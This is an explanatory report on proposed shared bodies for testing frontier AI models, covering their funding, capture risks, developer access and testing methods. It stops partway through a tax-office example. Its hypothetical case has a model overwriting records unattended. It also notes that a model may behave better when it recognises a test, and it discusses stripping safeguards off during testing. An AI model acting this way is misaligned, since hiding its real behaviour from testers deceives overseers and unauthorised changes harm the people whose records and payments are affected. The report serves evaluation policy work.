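# Shared technical assessment bodies for frontier AI models and whether governments and firms would follow them

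## What a shared assessment body would do, and what exists today

A shared assessment body for frontier AI models would test models and recommend the conditions under which its members should use them. Its members would be several governments or firms that jointly fund it, and each would keep the final decision. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. As of early December 2026, no known organisation did all of this. National institutes test models, an international network compares testing methods, and in autumn 2026 two groups of governments called for closer cooperation.

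A few developers train and supply frontier models, but almost any government or large firm may want to use one. The case for sharing assessments is that testing a model well takes specialists, computing power and the developer's cooperation, which few users can secure alone. If twenty ministries each ran the same test, they would also learn little more than one ministry that ran it properly.

Members fund a shared body jointly, unlike a national institute that lets others use its reports, so each member has some say in what the body tests and when. In a technical assessment, the body's own staff test the model and write up their findings. A finding is what a test showed about a model under stated test conditions. A condition of use is a limit or duty attached to using the model, such as a ban on unattended access to live systems or a duty to keep logs. A member deviates when it decides to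 use a model on terms other than those recommended, which members are free to do.

That freedom distinguishes the body from a regulator, which can give orders and punish those who ignore them. A standards organisation such as ISO specifies how to test or manage a whole class of products, but does not assess a particular company's latest release. Scientific panels review others' research, as in the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Developers test their own models with better access than any outsider gets, but they earn money from launching them.

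Members can still agree to make it harder or easier to deviate from the body's recommendations. Under a comply-or-explain rule, a member either follows a recommendation or publishes its reasons for not following it. A presumption of adequacy goes further by treating the shared assessment as legally sufficient unless a user shows that more is needed. Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's assessment as its own. In each case the force comes from the members' own laws and agreements, not from the body.

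### One recommendation, from test to user

Suppose a welfare ministry wants a new model for its benefits offices. A shared body recommends that offices may use the model for benefit claims but must not give it unattended write access to records, meaning permission to change them without a person's approval. The ministry is a deploying government, a state that uses a model in its own services. The case and its figures are invented.

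The body would first need pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before its release, often with some safeguards switched off so that testers can see what it can do. A developer can refuse access, allow three days when the testers need three weeks, or provide a version that differs from the one it later sells.

If the testers get access, they build a mock benefits office with fictitious claimants and run 1,000 claims through it twice. In the first round, a clerk must approve every change, and no wrong change reaches the database. In the second, the model works alone, and in 12 cases it overwrites a field it had no reason to change. Even a careful test like this can mislead, because the mock database may be tidier than a real one and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use.

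The drafters then have to turn the finding into advice. At the rate of 12 in 1,000, an office network that handles 50,000 claims a week would spoil about 600 records. Whether that is too many depends on how quickly clerks find the errors, what happens meanwhile to claimants whose payments stop, and how much it costs to have a person approve each change. No test settles those questions, so the drafters have to make a judgement, and members with different staffing costs may press them for different answers. The drafters also need to word the advice precisely, for example by specifying whether changes count as unattended when a clerk approves 200 of them with one click.

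The recommendation may also reach the ministry too late, after officials have signed the contract or the developer has replaced the tested version with a newer one.

If the ministry accepts the advice, it writes the condition into a rule or a contract. This is formal adoption, and it can fail to cover everyone who needs to follow the condition. If municipalities pay out the benefits, an instruction to ministry staff does not apply to municipal staff. If a contractor supplies the model as part of a larger claims package, the ministry has to bind the contractor as well.

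The condition is adopted in practice when users obey it. An administrator has to withhold write permission from the model's account, and a clerk has to read what she approves. When claims pile up, a manager may lend the model a clerk's login, or the clerk may approve the model's work without reading it. If records are damaged as a result and nobody tells the testers, they will have no reason to revise their advice for the next model.

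Formal adoption and actual practice can differ in either direction. The ministry above might have a perfect contract clause while its staff share a password. A bank with no duty to follow the body might still copy the condition into its settings because its security team trusts the testers. Measuring the body's influence by counting contracts would include the ministry and miss the bank. It also matters who makes an exception. Members may deviate, so a ministry can openly allow the model to change addresses unattended, but not payments. A local office that shares a login, however, is breaking a rule that its own ministry accepted.

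### The institutes that exist

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) does the technical part of a shared body's job. It is a directorate of a government department and tests frontier models by voluntary agreement with developers. Its advice goes first to British ministers. For example, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AISI to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks of AI. The UK alone funds AISI, which has no regular role in recommending conditions of use that other states can accept or reject.

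Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), changed its name in 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name fits an order President Donald Trump had given in late September for federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, as TechRadar reported in *'Yes, we will make that change'*. The centre is part of NIST, the US standards institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick charged it with developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and with helping industry to write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

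CAISI also tests models. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* described it as a Commerce Department unit that evaluates advanced models for safety and capabilities and has a part in the administration's framework for testing them before deployment. Its legal footing was still unsettled in June, when a House committee advanced a bill to put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By November it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Like AISI, the centre is funded by a single government and issues no conditions for other states. The halt in publication makes it even less like a shared body, because foreign ministries cannot act on findings they do not see.

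The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, so the member states already fund it jointly through the EU budget. It oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and can evaluate models itself. But it is a regulator with enforcement powers over developers, and it lacks an advisory role toward users. It does not give a Danish hospital or a Polish ministry recommended conditions for running a given model, which they would be free to reject.

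The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings many of these bodies together. It was founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, and the UK coordinates it in 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agree that evaluators should state an evaluation's purpose before running it, explain their methods so that others can repeat the work, give uncertainty estimates, and write headline results that a non-specialist can follow.

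The same list includes open questions that bear more directly on a shared body. Members had not settled what information evaluators should share, how flexible a common report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. The last question matters for the benefits office, where the danger comes from the model's connection to a database. The Network has run joint tests, but its published work covers methods and does not describe a common budget or recommend conditions of use. Its members also have national aims. NIST wrote that the US takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". Members with such aims can agree on how to measure a model and still disagree about who should use it.

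### What governments have asked for

China has gone furthest in founding a new organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, as well as 10 African and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). According to Xinhua, the organisation aims to promote international cooperation and governance and ensure that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair" (*29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

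Neither news report mentions model testing, and it is unconfirmed whether the organisation will do any. China's offers at the time of the launch concerned skills and access. President Xi Jinping pledged 5,000 training and seminar places for developing countries over five years, and centres for cooperation on applications, according to *What is WAICO?* in Financial Express. The training could eventually produce people able to test models, but an assessment service would need more than trained people.

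The September statement came from a different group, though Kazakhstan, a founder of the Shanghai organisation, also signed it. The office of the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, and the Dutch government published the text the next day. Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre started the initiative. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted leaders and ministers from 21 countries, plus the European Commission. The Straits Times, in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, counted 20 countries and the EU. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore.

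The signatories want developers to be required to test models before release, and they want qualified outside experts to get enough access from developers to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. They also ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that would set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

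The request for trusted evaluation in every region comes closest to a shared assessment body, since most countries have no AISI of their own and are unlikely to build one. The proposed UN institution is more like an inspectorate. It would help check whether developers keep to a standard, whereas the benefits office needs to know how to use a model already on sale. The statement is not binding. As the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), it creates no agency or global testing regime and sets no thresholds.

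According to Stanciuc, the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September. Their absence weakens it more than the missing detail does, because the US and China are home to most of the leading developers and the UK has the institute that is the most obvious model for others. Most of the signatories are states that will use frontier models but have little say over the companies that make them.

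On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants, many by video, for a meeting that ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the British and Japanese leaders took part, but their countries did not sign.

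The signatories commit themselves to "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". According to *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (ABC Color, 2026), the framework will draw on the International Network's work and focus on loss of control over AI systems and on malicious use, especially in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Signatories will publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. Developers promise to disclose known capabilities, limits and risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and to build in ways to shut them down. The parties will also study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.

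CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that the call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc pointed out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Libnanews, in *International security of the AI* (2026), found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French communiqué. The lack of sanctions would be tolerable for an advisory body, since members may decline its advice anyway. A larger gap is that a repository holds findings without advising on them. A ministry that looked up the model there might learn about the 12 overwritten fields but would still have to decide for itself whether to give the model access to its records. After the meeting, Japan's Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi favoured more exchange between countries on risk assessment and held that states could oversee models in different ways, a position that would suit an advisory body.

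On 30 November, Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that he was opening up AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries to help ensure that frontier models are safe, repeating an offer he had made at the Paris meeting. The UK holds the 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and he wants G20 members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Its four proposed guardrails are that people can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in; that developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and that AI serves the public good and is kept from bad actors. AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

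This plan starts with more in place than any other from 2026, because the testers are already employed. How far it would go towards a shared body depends on what "opening up" means. AISI could train other countries' staff, run joint tests with them, or send them finished assessments with advice attached. Only the last would give the benefits ministry something to adopt or decline. Even then, AISI would still be a British body rather than a shared one unless foreign governments also paid for it and helped choose its work. The Prime Minister's Office named no partner countries or funding terms.

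## Dependence on funders, AI companies and their home governments

Any shared assessment body depends on others for money and access to models. Whoever can withdraw either one can influence what the body tests and how it words its reports. If foreign governments paid for part of AISI's work, for example, they would gain a say in what it tests, and they could also stop paying. This dependence weakens the body's authority even if nobody uses their influence. A ministry that suspects the testers of softening a finding to please a funder or a developer has a reason to ignore the recommendation, and it can't easily check whether the suspicion is fair.

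An assessment body that loses a funder can cut its programme over several months while it asks other members for more money. But if a developer withholds a model, the assessment stops at once, and nobody else can supply a substitute because members wanted to know about that particular model.

### Four ways to pay

Suppose eight governments set up a body that costs $80 million a year. That is about what the UK spends on its own institute, AISI, judging by an Associated Press (2026) report that the US centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's budget. The table shows how the eight governments could raise the money.

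| Way to pay | Who pays in the example | If the largest payer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Each government pays $10 million | The other seven pay 14% more, or the body loses $10 million of work |
| Shares by national income | The largest economy pays 40%, or $32 million | The other seven pay 67% more, or the body loses $32 million of work |
| Fees per assessment | Customers buy 20 assessments at $4 million each | The body loses $4 million for each assessment the customer used to order |
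| Levy on developers | Developers pay 0.05% of $160 billion in AI investment | A developer with 40% of the investment withdraws $32 million |

A body funded in equal shares can best withstand one country leaving, but poorer countries could not afford to join. Each share in the example is as large as the entire budget of the US centre, and Kenya, which belongs to the International Network, would pay as much as the United States. The founders could set a smaller budget that everyone can afford, but it would fund fewer tests.

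Setting shares by national income solves that problem but creates a dominant payer. In the example, one government pays $32 million and the other seven together pay $48 million. If the largest payer leaves, the other seven must cover the full $80 million, so a $6 million share rises to $10 million. If they refuse, the body loses 40% of its income while its rent and computing contracts continue, so it would probably have to dismiss more than 40% of its staff.

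The largest funder can influence the body without even threatening to leave. A director who gets 40% of the budget from one government may put off testing a model that matters to a company in that country. How much the director has to worry about losing that money depends partly on what the government would lose by leaving. If the body publishes all its reports, a former member can still read them for free. If only members can read them, a member loses more by leaving, but countries outside the body get nothing, and they may need the advice most. As a compromise, the body could publish its reports but let only members choose which models it tests next and ask for help with their own systems.

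Members can also have equal votes regardless of how much they pay. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this arrangement at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where each member state contributes in line with its gross domestic product but has a single vote. Larger contributors have occasionally sought influence in proportion to their payments, mostly without success. An AI tester might find such pressure harder to resist, because its results are more likely than CERN's to hurt a company that a member wants to protect. It would also need developers to give it access to their models, whereas CERN owns its accelerators.

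A cap on contributions would limit the damage from losing a large payer. If no member could pay more than 20%, the largest payer in the example would give $16 million, and if it left, the others would have to pay 25% more instead of 67% more. A two-year notice period would give them time to find the money. But the cap would shift $16 million a year onto smaller members, and some governments would hesitate to join an organisation they could not leave quickly.

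A body that charges for each assessment earns money only when somebody orders one, so it has no money to examine a model that nobody has asked about. If governments are the customers, each does better to wait for another to order the test and then read the report. If developers are the customers, they can switch to a more lenient tester. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

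A levy makes developers pay without letting them choose the tester, and it raises more as the industry grows. It would also raise less in a slump, when developers may be cutting their own safety staff. Developers would argue over what counts as AI investment, since a company can use the same data centre for AI and for email. A developer that provides 40% of the body's money through a voluntary levy has as much leverage over it as a government that provides 40%. Developers cannot stop paying a levy imposed by law, but the legislature can repeal it. Most governments have no leading developer at home to tax, so they would have to tax foreign developers' sales in their territory.

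### Three designs and the risk of capture

Capture happens when an organisation that is meant to check an industry comes to serve it instead. The industry may pay the organisation, offer its staff jobs, or be the only source of the information it needs. Three designs for pooled AI assessment deal with this risk in different ways.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of developers and independent evaluators that would also work with governments. It would coordinate tests, set standards quickly and advise regulators. They worried that if developers could choose their own evaluators, evaluators would compete to be lenient. The consortium would therefore assign evaluators to each frontier model and could fix the price of the work. It might also hide the evaluator's identity from the developer, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubted that this was realistic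 in such a close-knit field. After testing, each evaluator would write a report and recommend approving or rejecting the model.

The proposal doesn't settle the voting rules or the source of funding. One option is for members with a conflict of interest, such as developers, to be passive members with no part in decisions or standards. Another is to follow CERN, where a committee of the main funders and states decides on broad aims and budgets while researchers run the daily work. Funding could come from fees, governments, contributions based on national income, or a mixture. The proposal warns that governments might threaten to cut funding to force a decision on the consortium. Developers would keep a similar power under any of these arrangements, because even a passive member with no vote can refuse to hand over its model.

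Koivula and Tlaie's proposed AI Assessment Fund would collect from each leading developer a fixed share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, for instance 0.05%. In 2025, when that spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion a company, each contribution would have been about $10 million to $50 million. The smallest would match the annual budget of the US centre. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so no developer would be a customer of the body assessing it.

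An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period, because a long partnership can create dependence too. They point out that some assessors will have come from AI companies and may still own shares they cannot yet sell, and others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. Assessors would therefore get a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

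Pooling the money stops one company from punishing one assessor. It gives less protection when all the contributors dislike the same test, because together they provide nearly all the income. The plan also relies on industry to start. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, bring together the first contributors and provide the first money. Governments could fund a shared body the same way if they wrote the contributions into law and appointed the board themselves.

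The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is the newest of the three designs, and the public knows least about it. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with other leading developers on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). In a policy statement, OpenAI promised "a voluntary effort now, with or without government support". On 24 September, citing people familiar with the matter, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

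OpenAI has confirmed that the companies are working together, but not that they have launched anything. The voting rules were still open in late September. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese account of The Information's report, 李 wrote that the companies had not decided how membership would work, and named no funder. The three founders are the most likely funders, which would make the body dependent on the companies whose models it is meant to set standards for.

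The companies modelled the authority on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The plan is weaker than the comparison suggests. US law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The new authority would have no government supervisor, and Stan noted that nobody had specified its enforcement powers. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration. According to 李, the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

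The authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. The working group was still debating whether the authority should test models itself, since some members thought the US centre lacked the resources for the growing amount of testing. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises the US centre. Some candidates had not yet been approached.

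Critics in the industry fear that the founders would use such a body to keep out competitors. The authority would decide which models count as frontier models and therefore need an assessment. Its working group did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, but they might later have to meet standards their rivals had written. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding an organisation, which may not solve the problem.

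The companies could also break competition law by pooling money and agreeing on standards. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that fixed prices for evaluations might need an exemption from US antitrust rules, and Koivula and Tlaie hope that an independent administrator would ease the concern. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that companies would need a narrow waiver from the US government before they could discuss pacing their work.

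The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September, may serve as that waiver because it says the companies will meet regularly to establish standards. If they rely on it, an industry-funded body would operate partly by permission of the US government. The accord also asks each company to have an outside party assess its safety practices, but it is voluntary. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that letting the companies police themselves was "no substitute for hard law" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026).

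### What testers can learn at each level of access

With public access, testers use the version that any customer can buy. This is enough for the mock-office test, which covers much of what the benefits ministry needs to know. Refusals are harder to interpret. If the model declines to help break into the database, it may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but be blocked by a safeguard. In the second case, a user who got round the safeguard could use the skill. Public access also begins only when the model is released, which may be too late for the ministry.

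Testing a model with its safeguards off can show whether it fails at a task because it lacks the skill or because the safeguards stop it. Suppose the model breaks into the mock database in 30 of 100 attempts without safeguards and in 1 of 100 with them. The testers would then know that the ministry's protection depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and the drafters could recommend that offices never use a version without them. If the model failed all 100 attempts in both conditions, the drafters would not need to give that advice, at least until the next version. Someone who tested only the public version might see 1 success in the first case and none in the second, and would hardly notice the difference.

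Internal records can reveal problems that a test of reasonable size would miss. If the model paid one in every 20,000 claims twice, a trial of 1,000 claims would have only about a 5% chance of catching the error. Yet an office network handling 50,000 claims a week would make two or three double payments every week. The developer may have seen the error in its own much larger trials. Its records could also show whether the test questions had leaked into the training data, which would inflate the results, and whether the model on sale is the one the outsiders tested.

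However, the developer decides which records to show unless someone can check that they are complete. Anthropic and OpenAI have said that they will embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety. This could give evaluators access to the records that matter, but its value to a shared body would depend on the terms. Ordinary employees can read many internal records that they aren't allowed to publish. If an embedded evaluator also needed the company's approval to publish a report, they might know why a ministry should not give the model access to its database but be unable to say so.

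Deeper access also gives developers and governments more reason to object. A model without safeguards is useful to criminals and foreign intelligence services, so the testers' building becomes a target. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and encrypted methods of analysis, which would let assessors examine a model without being able to copy it. These methods might reassure a developer worried about theft, but they would not address a government's objection to foreigners testing the model at all.

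### Two interventions from Washington

In June 2026 Anthropic switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US decision on export controls. The US government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

Such a block affects both users and testers. If the benefits ministry had built its claims service on one of these models, a good recommendation would not have helped once the model was blocked. The words "any foreign national" could also apply more widely than a ban on shipments abroad. Taken literally, they cover a Canadian or Kenyan tester working in Washington. A shared body would employ many such people, so it could not solve the problem by moving to the United States.

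The second intervention concerned only testing. On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* repeated the report that day, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior US official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. He added that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

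AISI had already missed one model. Earlier in September its director, Henry de Zoete, had written to a parliamentary committee that it had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, although it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. Mint wrote that the company appeared to be following the White House's request, but Anthropic could also have limited the release for its own reasons. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had twice declined within a month to submit a model to AISI.

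The timing embarrassed the British government. Burnham was at the UN General Assembly that week proposing a leading role for AISI in AI safety, while Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". British officials played down the effect of the request and said the two countries were working closely together.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's report, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. The Straits Times ran a Reuters report of the news, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which said that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions. There was therefore less public evidence for the reversal than for the request.

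The government reversed itself quickly, after 17 days, but a pause of that length can take up most of the time a tester gets. Robinson told the Los Angeles Times that only weeks now separate one generation of models from the next. If a developer gives outsiders three weeks before a release, a 17-day pause leaves them four days. In that time, testers could repeat an old test on the new model, but they could hardly build a new mock office and run 1,000 claims through it twice. The reversal also restored only the companies' freedom to share, so they could still refuse, as they could before.

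The White House seems to have needed only a request, not a law, to do this. AISI, the best-funded government institute of its kind, could do little except point to its good relations with the companies. More money would not have helped, because a developer has more to fear from its own government than from a foreign institute it has disappointed. A shared body with eight member governments would have more diplomats to protest on its behalf, but Washington might not want to share a dangerous model with any of those governments.

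Access to models can also serve as a reward for compliance. In the Financial Times on 1 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led international forum that would set standards and provide impartial analysis of capabilities and risks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Its analysts would probably get the models they needed, since a leading developer suggested the idea. But a government that set aside a recommendation might lose access to the model. A benefits ministry with a good local reason to let the model change addresses unattended would therefore hesitate to deviate from the forum's advice, and members' compliance would be weak evidence that they found that advice convincing.

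### Ways to reduce the dependence

Governments could use their joint purchasing power to get access for their testers. The shared body's eight member governments might agree to buy only from developers that give it a model three weeks before release, with the safeguards off. If each government spent $100 million a year on AI models, a developer that refused would risk $800 million. That would matter to a small company, but a developer with revenue of $50 billion would be risking 1.6% of it and might decide that delaying a launch would cost more. The members would also have to enforce the rule. If the excluded model were clearly the best at detecting tax fraud or handling medical records, ministries would soon ask for exceptions, and the first exception would show the developer that it could wait for others instead of giving access.

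Joint purchasing cannot overcome an export ban, because a company barred from selling abroad cannot meet foreign buyers' demands. It might work better against an informal request for a delay. The developer could tell the White House what the delay would cost in lost contracts, and an administration that wants its companies to succeed abroad might listen.

Open-weight models remove this dependence more completely in the cases they cover. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computing power can run the model. A shared body could download such a model, remove the safeguards itself and repeat its tests on the same version years later. Neither the developer nor its government could switch off the body's copy. The benefits ministry could also keep a copy in case its main supplier had to withdraw.

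The body would still depend on developers and governments in other ways. The weights do not include the developer's internal records, and outsiders usually get the weights only on release, so testing before release would still require the developer's permission. The body would also need chips to run the models, and governments can restrict chip exports too. Developers choose which models to open and may keep their strongest ones closed. A body that tested only open models would gain independence, but it could not advise its members on many of the products they want to buy. Advice on open models is also harder to apply, because a contractor can alter a model and supply a version the body never tested.

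A legal right of access would require developers to admit testers, rather than relying on their goodwill. Voluntary promises give developers more discretion. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported, for example, that developers that signed the Paris call agreed to allow some independent testing. The European Commission already has the power to evaluate general-purpose models. If several governments gave a shared body a similar right, they could make access a condition of selling in their markets and fine companies that refused. The law would have to specify how early testers get the model, for how long and with which safeguards off. Otherwise a developer could comply by handing over the public version on launch day.

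A right of this kind is strongest against a developer that needs the market and whose home government hasn't forbidden it to cooperate. If the US government forbids what the EU or Canada demands, the company has to break one law or leave one market, and it will probably obey the government with more power over its offices and executives. A duty in American law would avoid this conflict, but it might not last. The Trump administration cancelled earlier requirements for developers to share safety test results with the federal government, and a requirement to share them with a foreign body is unlikely to be more secure.

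The members could also invite the US to join. It would then receive the body's findings and have less reason to fear what foreign testers might do with American models. It could issue a standing export licence for named staff and agree to finish its own security review within, say, ten days. But if contributions followed national income, the US would probably be the largest funder, and could then cut off both its money and most of the leading models. The cap on contributions would be most useful in this case, because the body could survive losing $16 million while it argued over access. The body could also keep working during a dispute with Washington if it regularly tested Chinese and European models, though the US might be unwilling to join a body that tested models for China as well.

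## From test results to conditions of use

Once testers have access to a model, they must take seven steps to produce advice that a ministry can write into a contract. They define the use and the harm, choose tests, draw out the model's full ability, estimate the uncertainty, judge the safeguards, draft a condition, and set an expiry date or a trigger for retesting. National institutes have agreed on much of the method for the first four steps but have published much less on the last three, which turn findings into advice.

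### Choosing a test and getting the model to do its best

According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the French evaluation institute INESIA advises testers who are short of time to start by settling which decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. In the benefits office, the decision is whether the model may change records unattended, and the harm is a wrong change that stops somebody's payment. If officials would refuse unattended access at any error rate above 1 in 10,000, the testers know before they start that a trial of 1,000 claims is too small to justify granting it.

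The next step is to find a test that represents the intended use. In July 2026 the ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first joint guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They advise evaluators to define the ability they want to measure, explain why a test captures it, and avoid tests so easy that all the best models score near the top. The guidance covers tests that a computer grades, which are cheap to run but biased towards whatever a computer can score. In the mock office, a program can detect at once that the model has overwritten a field, but it will have more trouble judging whether a letter correctly explained a widow's right to appeal.

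A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not draw it out. To rule out the second explanation, testers improve the instructions, let the model reason for longer or give it better tools, a process called capability elicitation. If they tune the instructions on the same questions they later report, the result will overstate the model's ability. The International Network therefore recommends, as a rule of thumb, using separate sets of questions for a first look (two to five questions), tuning (70–80%) and the final result (20–30%). A small test of 300 questions would then have only 60 to 90 for the final result.

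### Three rounds of joint testing

Members of the Network have tested their methods together three times, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The first two exercises showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes", according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. In the second exercise, Singapore, Japan and the UK led a test of whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages. Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Australia also took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The published lists for the second and third exercises name no American participant, although the US belongs to the Network.

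The third exercise tested AI agents, which plan a task and use tools to carry it out. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Two unnamed models did the tasks and two others graded them. People from the participating countries then checked the grades in their own languages. A single institute would struggle to find enough qualified speakers to do this, which is one of the better arguments for pooling the work.

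The agents behaved safely in only about 40% of cases in English. That was slightly more often than in other languages overall, though in some categories they did worse in English. In its best language, Model A behaved safely in about 57% of cases, compared with about 35% for Model B. The highest rate in an earlier exercise, where models only held conversations, was about 99%. AISI cautioned that the data were limited and that the two exercises used different models and topics.

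The testers deliberately gave the agents few guardrails, to bring out basic safety problems, so a ministry should not expect the 40% rate in its own offices. They also kept the models anonymous, so a buyer could not tell which one to avoid. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), the summary from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the aim as improving methods, not ranking models.

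The result about grading is more useful to a shared body. One grading model disagreed with the human annotators in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. In most languages the grading models were more lenient than the annotators, because they missed nuances and inconsistencies. An assessment body could use such a model to sort thousands of transcripts, but people would need to check the ones that a recommendation depends on.

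The UK led the other strand, on cyber tasks. Testers from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open models through two public sets of tasks and varied one setting at a time. One model became less accurate when they made its output more random, while the other's accuracy hardly changed. Faults in the test computers affected 13–40% of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may have understated the models' ability. An institute working alone could easily have mistaken such a fault for a weakness in the model.

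The July 2026 guidance takes up many of these lessons, but it does not cover how to interpret results, test safeguards, assess agents in depth, or measure how a model tends to behave and how much it helps a human user. It also leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice and what evaluators with little money should do first. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. Until it appears, anyone drafting a condition for the benefits office would have an agreed method for testing the model by asking it questions, but very little guidance on testing it with a live database.

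### What a clean result allows

Suppose a tax office wants a model to answer 100,000 taxpayer questions a day. A reply causes harm if it reveals another taxpayer's details. Testers run 300 realistic, independent queries and find no leak.

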